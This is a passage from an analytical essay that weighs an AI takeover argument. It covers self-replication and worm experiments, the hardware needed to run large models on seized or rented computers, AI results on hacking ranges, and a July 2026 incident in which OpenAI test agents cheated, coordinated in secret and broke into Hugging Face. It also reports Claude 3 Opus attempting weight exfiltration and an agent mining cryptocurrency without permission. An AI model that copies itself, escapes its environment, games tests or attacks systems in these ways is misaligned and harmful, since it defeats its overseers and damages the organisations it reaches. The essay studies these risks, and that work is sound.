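| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | Its own |

OpenAI's models improved over a similar period. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 left no working copy in a combined 132 runs, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, left one in 12 of 36 runs.

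The three Claude models differed mainly in what they could do after breaking in. All of them took control of the target almost every time. Opus 4 moved the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37, but then mostly failed to get the copied model to answer. Opus 4.6 could generally complete every step. When the flaw is easy to exploit, then, the hard part is transferring a very large file and getting complicated software to run on an unfamiliar machine. This is ordinary engineering work, which developers are training models to do anyway.

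Among the open models, Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model with more than four times as many weights, and it needed only one accelerator instead of two. Many of the larger model's runs failed when the agent that had broken in was supposed to hand the copying over to a second agent. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out and context windows that filled up. They did not tune the harness for any model, so better software around the same weights might have raised the success rates.

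All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which raises some of them considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, so their success rates over all runs were 7% and 15%. The higher figures, which exclude refusals, are the relevant ones for the takeover argument, because an AI that had decided to copy itself would have no reason to refuse. Refusals do matter if a person orders a model to spread, but the researchers found them inconsistent and could often avoid them by describing the task differently.

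The samples are also small. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. The range for Opus 4.6 is about 65% to 90%. The gap between these two models is far too large to be chance, but a difference of a few percentage points could be.

### From one copy to a chain

To test chain replication, the researchers saved the state of a computer on which an agent had installed a working copy, then launched an attack from it on a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B had succeeded in 19% of runs at the first hop. Its copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%) at the second hop and 6 of 94 (6%) at the third.

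If the AI gets one try at each hop and the chain ends with the first failure, the chance of completing all three is

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. That sounds reassuring, but nothing in the situation limits an AI to one try. Suppose that it gets ten tries at each hop, and that each try has the same chance of success whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or 88%, at the first hop. It is 61% at the second and 46% at the third. Multiplied together, these give about 25%. With thirty tries at each hop, the figure is about 79%.

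A stronger model would be more likely to complete a chain of hops, even without repeated tries. One that succeeded 81% of the time at every hop would complete three hops in 0.81³, or 53%, of attempts. Opus 4.6 isn't an example of this because it copied Qwen to the new computer instead of itself, so later hops would depend on Qwen's ability. If Opus 4.6 made the first hop and Qwen had to make the next two at the rates above, the chance of completing all three would be 0.81 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 1 in 230.

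A correct copy of the weights is exact, so the falling rates do not show that the model gets worse with each generation. Agents at the second hop took control of their target more often than those at the first, in 94% of runs against 64%, but failed more often when they then had to move the weights and start the model. This may be because each agent arranged the files and settings on its new computer in its own way, which left the next agent a less tidy machine than the researchers' original. The targets also differed, and the study was not designed to separate these causes.

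In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent on each new machine. In a stricter variant, the agent had to start the new copy itself. Qwen3.5-122B left a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs, and Qwen3.6-35B did so in 1 of 16.

The most striking demonstration had no such help. The researchers rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and put a web application with a different flaw on each of the last three. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian computer with a single prompt that contained no instructions for exploiting the flaws. The agent broke into the second computer, installed its own weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third computer, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or a little under an hour per hop. The researchers stopped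 the experiment while the last copy was still running and able to continue.

This demonstration meets every condition in Pan and colleagues' definition and is chain replication in the full sense. Because it is a single demonstration, it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed. Each computer also had a setting that pointed the AI to the next target, so the AI never had to look for one.

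### A worm that kept trying

The arithmetic for repeated tries assumed that a failure doesn't affect the next attempt. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether this assumption is realistic. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm controlled by an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one accelerator. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop it by fixing the flaws those attacks use. The Toronto worm examined each computer it met and devised an attack for it. The researchers withheld the details of how it did this.

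They released it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers resembling a company's. On average it identified flaws on 31.3 of the machines, gained full control of 23.1 and started copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains reached seven generations. (The paper's summary gives the share of the network that the worm broke into as 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is the share of the 31.3.)

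Individual attempts succeeded much less often. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, multiplied the worm's success rates for finding a flaw, exploiting it and installing a copy, and got about 37% for a complete attempt. The worm did better overall because its copies kept returning to computers that earlier attempts had failed to infect, each trying a slightly different approach.

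The spread slowed as the copies ran out of easy targets and were left with computers that were difficult for this model to capture. If each attempt on each computer had had an independent 37% chance of success, five attempts would have captured 90% of the machines, and a week of attempts would have captured nearly all of them. Repeated attempts therefore help a great deal, but less than this calculation implies. Fewer of the machines would presumably be difficult for a stronger model.

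The worm is also a hard case for the definition. Only 5 of the 33 computers counted as having accelerators. The others were too small to run the model, so a copy there was only a harness that sent its questions to a model running elsewhere. In a real attack, that model would run on an accelerator the worm had captured. In the week-long runs, it ran on a shared pool that the researchers provided, because they had only 30 accelerators for all their parallel experiments. Those runs therefore measured the spread of the harness. In a separate test, the worm installed and started its model on a captured machine with a real accelerator in 22 of 32 attempts, or about 69%.

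The worm also had help with copying itself. When the model had to write every command, it kept making errors in setting up software on new machines. The researchers gave it ready-made tools for packing, installing and starting its own program, and with these it copied itself to 88% of the computers it had taken over, though it still had to fix whatever went wrong. A person releasing a worm could supply such tools, but an AI that escaped without a human accomplice would have to write them. A small model from 2025 could not do this reliably, but a much more capable one probably could.

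### Household devices

The Toronto and Palisade experiments both needed at least one computer with a powerful accelerator. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman argued that small models might be only months from being able to copy themselves without one, across internet-connected ovens, television boxes and similar devices. They showed that a model with 26 billion weights could run, very slowly, when split across 15 cheap television boxes. They also found that a model with 9 billion weights could get a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

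The replication test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices, with a worm planted on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight computers in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

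Zhou and Freeman conclude that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" can replicate from end to end in these simplified tests. The number of such models is growing. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's study. Z.ai has since released a successor, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the new model can independently build complete attacks on software.

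But GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server throughout, because the simulated devices were too small for it. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, GLM-5.2 installed a different model, with 8 billion weights, on each device. The experiment thus combines two of the hard cases, because GLM-5.2 left surrogate copies behind while its own weights stayed where they were. If somebody had switched off the server, the devices would have held eight small models, and models of that size could not manage the whole process in the same study.

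The devices were also easy to access. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, and the devices let in anyone on the network without a login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and treat their success rate as an upper bound for real devices.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, went further and wrote that the experiment showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right about self-replication as defined here, and the open access supports his point about hacking. His complaint about agency rests partly on the researchers having told the programs to spread. The experiment tested what AI can do, so this is not a good objection to it, though it would be a good objection to a claim about what AI would do without being told.

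The warning depends on Zhou and Freeman's forecast that a small open-weight model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They based this date on how quickly such models had improved, and they call it a rough estimate that assumes the same rate continues. A small model that capable could carry its own weights from device to device and would not need a server. Another of their results suggests that a small model might need less improvement than its first attempts imply. A model with 9 billion weights left notes for later copies about what had gone wrong. Without any change to the weights, the notes raised the success rate at getting a model running on unfamiliar hardware from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

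### Planted flaws, missing defences and a named target

Critics of all these experiments say the targets were too easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive computer security, comparing Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought the research was valuable but expected the outcome to look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

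Air and colleagues acknowledge most of the ways their test was easier than a real attack. They put an easily exploited flaw in every target and named the target in the prompt. The targets had none of the layers of protection that companies normally use to block or notice intruders. Each application also contained login details for the computer it ran on. Real applications rarely do, so a real intruder would usually have more work to do after getting in.

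Their main reply is that they set out to study what happens after a break-in. Earlier work had either given the AI access or studied hacking without replication, and they wanted to know whether a model could hack a computer and copy itself there in one continuous run, and whether the copy could then do the same. They also say that hacking ability is improving independently of their work. This is a fair defence of using easily hacked computers in the experiment. But it means the 81% and the 33% are closer to estimates of how often an AI would succeed after finding a poorly defended computer with the right hardware, and not estimates of how often it would succeed on the internet.

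Guan and colleagues accept similar limits. Every machine on their network had at least one flaw and could reach every other machine, and no software monitored the network for intruders. But they chose kinds of flaws that attackers regularly use. They also added three machines with flaws that became public in 2026, after their model's training had ended. The worm read the public warnings and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Its success therefore did not depend only on attacks the model had memorised, although a network on which every computer has a known, unrepaired flaw is still much easier to attack than most.

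Air and colleagues have a weaker answer to the objection about the named target, as they acknowledge. A copy needs a computer it can reach, with a flaw it can exploit and accelerators with enough memory. Only a small fraction of the servers on the internet have suitable accelerators, and the team thinks finding vulnerable ones is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they did not test this step. They expect the bottleneck to ease as capable models get smaller and more organisations install accelerators.

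In the four-machine chain, the AI made three copies in under three hours, but the researchers had rented suitable computers for it and told it where each one was. An AI searching for its own targets would have to try many unsuitable computers and would risk discovery each time. Its copies would multiply only if each made more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removed it. At the third hop's 6% success rate, each copy would need about 17 tries to do that, all of them on suitable machines.

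In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached". That seems accurate, and a copy is no smarter than the original. But the second premise only requires the AI to get its weights running somewhere else, and a worm that carries its own planner does that.

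### The weights that nobody has copied

The experiments leave little doubt that an AI can install and start a copy of a model whose files it already has. Models far weaker than a superintelligent AI do this regularly, and they improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. A superintelligent AI would presumably find this step easy.

No experiment here shows one of the strongest closed models copying its own weights. The models that copied themselves were all open-weight, and there is little evidence on whether a closed model could get its weights out of its developer's systems. In *RepliBench*, models had trouble extracting weights protected by realistic defences, but those models were from early 2025. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues that concerns willingness more than ability. After researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would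 retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison condition. This was a controlled test, and the model did not have to defeat a real company's security.

The size of the files is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Nolan reports that some of the leading closed models may have more than 5 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, as in Kimi K3, that would be about 2.5 terabytes, roughly twenty times as much data to move at each hop. Intelligence might help an AI hide the transfer or compress the file, but it would still have to send a very large amount of data out of a building whose owners have good reason to watch for it. An AI could avoid the problem by distilling a smaller successor or leaving a surrogate, but either would be less capable than the original.

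## Whether seized computers could run a superintelligent AI

The third premise of the takeover argument is that an AI can seize enough computing power to keep its abilities. The number of machines it has infected is a poor measure of this, because sending the weights to another computer achieves little if that computer can't run them. Most of the computers that the Toronto worm captured, for instance, were too small to run its model. A single room of closely linked accelerators can be more useful to an AI than a million small devices.

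Nobody knows how large a superintelligent AI would be, so any calculation has to start from the sizes of existing models.

### The memory that one copy needs

Consider a model with one trillion weights that take one byte each. They fill 1,000 gigabytes. The accelerators in Palisade's replication experiments had 80 gigabytes of memory each, and

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5,

so the model needs at least 13 of them. Smaller models need far fewer. Air and colleagues used only two for the Qwen model with 122 billion weights.

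The count also depends on how precisely the software stores each weight. This table gives the smallest number of 80-gigabyte accelerators that can hold the weights.

| Number of weights | At two bytes each | At one byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 122 billion | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| 5 trillion | 125 | 63 | 32 |

Some leading closed models may belong in the last row or beyond it. All the figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and longer texts need more.

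Fewer accelerators are needed if each has more memory. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) describes a model with one trillion weights, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, running on one standard server with eight GPUs (graphics chips, the most common kind of accelerator). At one byte per weight, the model would take up 1,000 gigabytes, but eight 80-gigabyte chips hold only 640, so Xiaomi must have used less than a byte per weight, chips with more memory, or both. But very few homes or ordinary offices have such a server.

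Each extra copy of the AI needs much less hardware than the first, because accelerators that already hold the weights can use them for many conversations at once. Each conversation needs only its own working memory. Five linked accelerators might therefore barely run one agent, while 13 might run a whole team.

A model can sometimes run on a graphics card that has too little memory for it, but much more slowly. In *Day 13*, the programmer oblivionis (2026) had a model with 27 billion weights that took up 15.3 gibibytes after compression, and a graphics card with 12 gibibytes of memory. The computer could have kept some of the model's layers in its ordinary memory, but the speed of that memory and of the connection to it would then have determined how fast the model ran.

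### The links between machines

The same problem is worse when the missing memory is in another building. There are two basic ways to spread a model over several machines. In the first, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, runs them and passes the result to the next machine. In the second, all the machines share the work inside every layer, so they have to exchange results at every layer.

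Suppose, for illustration, that 13 machines in different cities each hold some of a model's layers, and that a message between two of them takes 50 milliseconds. Each token has to go round all 13, which takes 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 seconds even if the chips take no time. A 1,300-token answer, or roughly 1,000 English words, then takes at least 14 minutes. If the machines instead share the work inside each layer, and the model has 60 layers with two exchanges in each, a token takes 120 × 0.05 = 6 seconds and the answer takes over two hours. Inside a server, the links between accelerators cut each delay to microseconds, which is why operators put the parts of a large model close together.

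A superintelligent AI could reduce the delays between seized computers but not eliminate them, because no signal travels faster than light. It could pick machines that are near one another, or redesign itself so that its parts exchange messages less often. While one machine waits for its turn on one answer, it can also work on another, so a scattered network can produce many answers at once even though each of them is slow. That suits a job that splits into independent pieces, but not a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

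### Fifteen television boxes

The 15 television boxes in the device study by Zhou and Freeman are a real example of a scattered model. Together they ran a version of Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, with 26 billion weights. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan, so none could hold the model alone. The Dispute Index gives the resulting speed as 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,300-token answer takes

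1,300 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 3,333 seconds,

or about 56 minutes.

On a single Apple computer with an M4 Max chip, oblivionis measured about 90 tokens a second from a Gemma 4 model of the same size, some 230 times as fast as the television boxes. In the same test, the model produced over 700 tokens of reasoning before it began a one-sentence explanation of a technical term, which delayed the answer by more than eight seconds. The television boxes would have needed about half an hour to produce that much reasoning.

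The boxes are also poor value for money. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist's $1,042 machine with three second-hand accelerators, which runs a model with 35 billion weights at about 100 tokens a second. The 15 boxes cost $825 and are roughly 250 times slower with a smaller model.

At the other extreme, small models can run on a cheap device. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes installing a Google model with one billion weights on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second.

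| Hardware | Number of weights | Tokens per second | Time for 1,300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 television boxes | 26 billion | 0.39 | 56 minutes |
| Small home computer | 1 billion | 13 | 100 seconds |
| One Apple computer | 26 billion | 90 | 14 seconds |
| Three second-hand accelerators | 35 billion | 100 | 13 seconds |
| Xiaomi's eight-GPU server | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1.3 seconds |

People ran these tests separately and with different software, so only the large differences mean much.

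By these figures, a million infected television boxes would make about 66,700 groups of 15. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the groups would produce about 26,000 tokens a second in total, as much as 260 of the hobbyist's machines, which would cost about $270,000 altogether. A million infected devices could therefore provide less useful computing power than a medium-sized company can buy. Better software could increase their output, since each box spends much of its time waiting for the others.

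A larger model would run even more slowly on such devices. If each box held as many weights as in the experiment, a model with one trillion weights would need about 577 boxes. If the time per token also grew in proportion, a 1,300-token answer would take about 36 hours. An agent may call its model hundreds of times in one task, and 200 such answers would take about 300 days. Xiaomi's server would produce the same 260,000 tokens in under five minutes.

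Even at 0.39 tokens a second, one group of boxes produces about 34,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a short novel, so an AI could do a good deal of planning over several months if nobody was looking for it. Zhou and Freeman think that a worm of this kind might take days to double in number but would be difficult to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off. If it doubled every three days, it would grow from 15 boxes to about a million in seven weeks, provided that it kept finding vulnerable devices and nobody removed it. But it could run only copies of a small model on them, and those would amount to a superintelligent AI only if a small model can be one.

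### Who owns the accelerators

An AI that needs large, closely linked machines could run on far fewer computers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold accelerators with the combined calculating speed of about 20 million NVIDIA H100s, and that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running. The H100 is an 80-gigabyte accelerator that Palisade used in some of its tests.

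Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about 5 million units, a quarter of the world's supply. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

AI companies often use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million units for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, but the five estimates add up to about 6 million, well under half of the units running at the time. Advertising systems,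 search engines and thousands of cloud customers use much of the rest.

This concentration makes it harder for an AI to seize most of the world's computing power, because it would have to get past a handful of rich companies with large security teams, but it is less of an obstacle to running at all. About 24% of the supply lies outside the five big owners and China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of this remainder to "Other" customers, outside the main categories. If the remainder also makes up 24% of the chips that were running, it comes to about 3.8 million units. One per cent of that is 38,000, enough to hold nearly 3,000 copies of a trillion-weight model at 13 accelerators each. The real number would be lower, because the unit measures calculating speed rather than memory and the chips would have to be in linked groups, but the AI would need only one such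 group to keep running.

The big companies also have less control over their chips than their ownership suggests. When a cloud company rents out a server, the customer decides what runs on it and has to protect its own account. An intruder could therefore use Google's accelerators by breaking into a careless customer's account, without breaching Google itself.

### Renting instead of seizing

If the AI can pay for computers, it might not need to break into any. Rented accelerators come in linked groups, and the customer may use them at full power all day, so heavy use alone doesn't look odd. On a seized machine, the AI has to share the chips with their rightful user or push that user out, and the owner can wipe the machine at any moment. Someone who has paid for a server full of accelerators also has a strong reason to notice if they are busy with something else. But renting takes money and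 a customer identity, and the cloud company can close the account. Identity checks stopped the models of early 2025 in the AI Security Institute's tests.

METR examined this route in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), which considers a population of AI agents that earn money, obtain hardware and avoid shutdown without anyone controlling them. It found no decisive barrier to such a population becoming large. METR estimated that if the agents captured 5% of the money taken through one common kind of email fraud, they would have hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might also buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. METR estimated that such chips made up roughly a tenth of the computing power then available for inference.

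If the agents had an income of $200 million a year and an accelerator cost $3 an hour, they could rent about 7,600 accelerators all year round, enough to hold some 585 copies of a trillion-weight model. Each copy could run several agents at once, so this might mean thousands of workers. The operation would still be small by the industry's standards. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, 250 times the agents' income.

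METR's analysis is two years old, and some of its figures are probably out of date. Gaming chips must now make up a smaller share of total computing power, because OpenAI's computing power alone grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The agents would also compete for hardware with companies that have far more money. But models have become much better at the paid work and hacking that could bring in the income, which makes the first half of METR's scenario more plausible than it was in 2024.

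More recently, METR studied AI companies, where hardware is hardly a problem because their data centres already have the right chips with the weights loaded. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised the findings in an episode recorded in May 2026. At all four companies METR studied, models could start "minimal rogue deployments", meaning small unauthorised operations with aims of their own, such as getting more computing power. The models were too poor at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage at the time. Models have improved since then, so the finding that they couldn't do meaningful damage is more likely to be out of date than the finding that they could start these deployments.

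At least one AI agent has already diverted computing power in this way. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. But the people who run a company's data centre can shut down an operation inside it, so an AI that expected them to do so would still need somewhere else to run.

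### How small a superintelligent AI could be

All these obstacles would be smaller for a smaller AI, and small models are improving quickly, as Palisade's tests showed. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre accelerators a "clear, high-value target" for an AI worm but do not think a worm strictly needs them. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is evidence that great intelligence doesn't require a data centre. A superintelligent AI would be better than any human engineer at making models efficient, and it could apply that skill to itself.

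The brain shows that some physical system can be that efficient, but not that a program for existing chips can be, or that an AI could find such a program in the time it had. Compression also has a hard limit. The 768-megabyte model in Saxton's test, for example, couldn't hold a terabyte of incompressible knowledge. An AI could keep facts on an ordinary disk and look them up, but it would still need enough weights to know what to look for and how to use what it found.

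Today's small models know less than large ones, and they can also fail to follow simple instructions. Saxton told the model that it controlled exactly three devices, including a kitchen light, and had to refuse requests about anything else. When asked to switch on a garage light, which was not on the list, it issued the command anyway. A version with four times as many weights might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the computer had only 3 available.

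Better methods usually help large models as well as small ones, so if a discovery lets a model with 27 billion weights do what once took a trillion, a trillion-weight model built with the same discovery will probably do more. Developers competing to build the first superintelligent AI would therefore use the hardware they have, and that AI is likely to be near the largest size its developer can run. It would be the hardest to run on stolen computers. Later systems could be superintelligent with fewer weights, because methods improve while the standard for superintelligence, the best humans, stays roughly the same. The third premise could therefore be false when the first superintelligent AI appears and true a few years later. That AI might also shorten the delay by doing the research itself, if it had enough computing power to run the experiments and train its smaller successor.

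Speed also affects an AI's ability. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) argues that a fast model can follow dozens of lines of reasoning in the time a slower one takes to produce a single answer, then check them and correct its mistakes. Xiaomi was advertising a product, but the argument is sound for problems whose answers a model can check. An AI that copied all its weights to slower hardware could therefore be less capable there, at least on tasks with a deadline. Nolan notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, where developers can more easily watch them and shut them down.

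### Weaker copies that work for a stronger original

A large AI could still use computers too small to run it. It might do the difficult planning on a few accelerators and leave routine steps to small models on seized computers. Alternatively, the seized computers could run only a harness and send queries to the large model, as in *Personality self-replicators*. Either arrangement would let an AI act in many places while running only one copy of its own weights.

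As the mistake with the garage light suggests, a small model may carry out a step that its instructions ruled out. The original can catch this only by checking the work, which uses some of the computing power it was trying to save. A superintelligent AI would presumably give clearer instructions than a person does and know which jobs its helpers could manage. Models also need less supervision each year, so this objection is weaker than it would have been in 2024.

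A more basic weakness is that the arrangement depends on the original. If people shut the original down, only the weaker helpers remain. They could still store its weights, because ordinary disks can together hold a 1,000-gigabyte file, and storage needs no accelerators. To restart the original, they would have to obtain a suitable group of accelerators, assemble the file there and run it. Small models made mistakes when combining steps like these in Anthropic's tests, and even a more capable helper would still need to find the accelerators.

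## Whether AI systems can break into defended organisations

The fourth premise of the takeover argument is that the AI can break into the computers of advanced laboratories. Palisade's agents broke into most of their targets, but the researchers had put an easily exploited flaw in each one. Organisations with valuable equipment usually try to remove such flaws, and many employ people to watch for intruders.

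How much a break-in proves depends on the target. Breaking into a network where testers have planted a weakness shows that an AI can find a route that is guaranteed to exist and follow it to the end. If the testers built the network carefully and planted nothing, success shows that the AI can find mistakes that competent people didn't know they had made. Neither result is good evidence about whether an AI could break into an organisation with staff on watch, who can close the route partway through and remove the intruder. The best evidence on that question comes from an accident in July 2026.

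### A weak network with a planted route

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An agent has to work through the network alone, linking many steps and recovering when one fails. A range called The Last Ones imitates a small company with weak defences, and AISI planted a route through it. The attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

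In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts a month later. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from about 96% to about 98% would be enough to raise the chance of finishing from 30% to 60%.

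AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks if somebody directed it to and first gave it access to the network. The test range had no defensive software and no staff responding, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

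### A hardened network with nobody on guard

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles a laboratory more closely than The Last Ones does. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with a security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

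AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. An unrelated fault cut short one other run.

| Model | Network | Planted route | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
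| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20. But the change since April is far too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was also lower, at $168 against $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

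Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the models behaved and of the test's limits. Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its ranges before. An organisation that has dealt with every known technique will stop an attacker that can only repeat them, but it might not stop one that can do research.

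AISI ran the models without the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, which normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. That is the right condition for the takeover argument, just as it was right to leave refusals out of Palisade's success rates. A more serious limitation is that a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after first breaking in. The test is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about entering one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

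The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways to break in. For example, Zero Energy had no staff to deceive, whereas a superintelligent AI could try to deceive the staff of a laboratory.

Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but no security team to notice and respond to an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, which would have given a team some time to act. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack at that speed could start and finish overnight, while the staff were away.

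GPT-6 Astra never failed a completed run on Zero Energy, but it did less well on other targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34.

AI models are improving at hacking so quickly that any one test result is a poor guide to the following year. AISI measures the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the leading models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold per year. Later models beat both projections.

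### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company's internal systems, although nobody had told them to. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what agents had thought and done. OpenAI decided which dates they could investigate.

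The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30–40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. Around 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which later failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

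On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts on the open internet. By the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, agents were running their own programs on one of the company's servers, and by early Sunday they had spread much further and were reading private databases and code. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July, about three days after the login details were found. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face dates the attack to 9–13 July and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. Most of the actions failed, but the few that worked got the agents steadily further in.

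Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the damage as limited. The intruders reached several internal clusters, some internal datasets and several of the passwords and keys its services use. The company found no evidence that they had altered the public models or datasets, and checked that the software it publishes was clean. Many other organisations download from Hugging Face, so tampering could have affected them too.

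#### What the agents wanted

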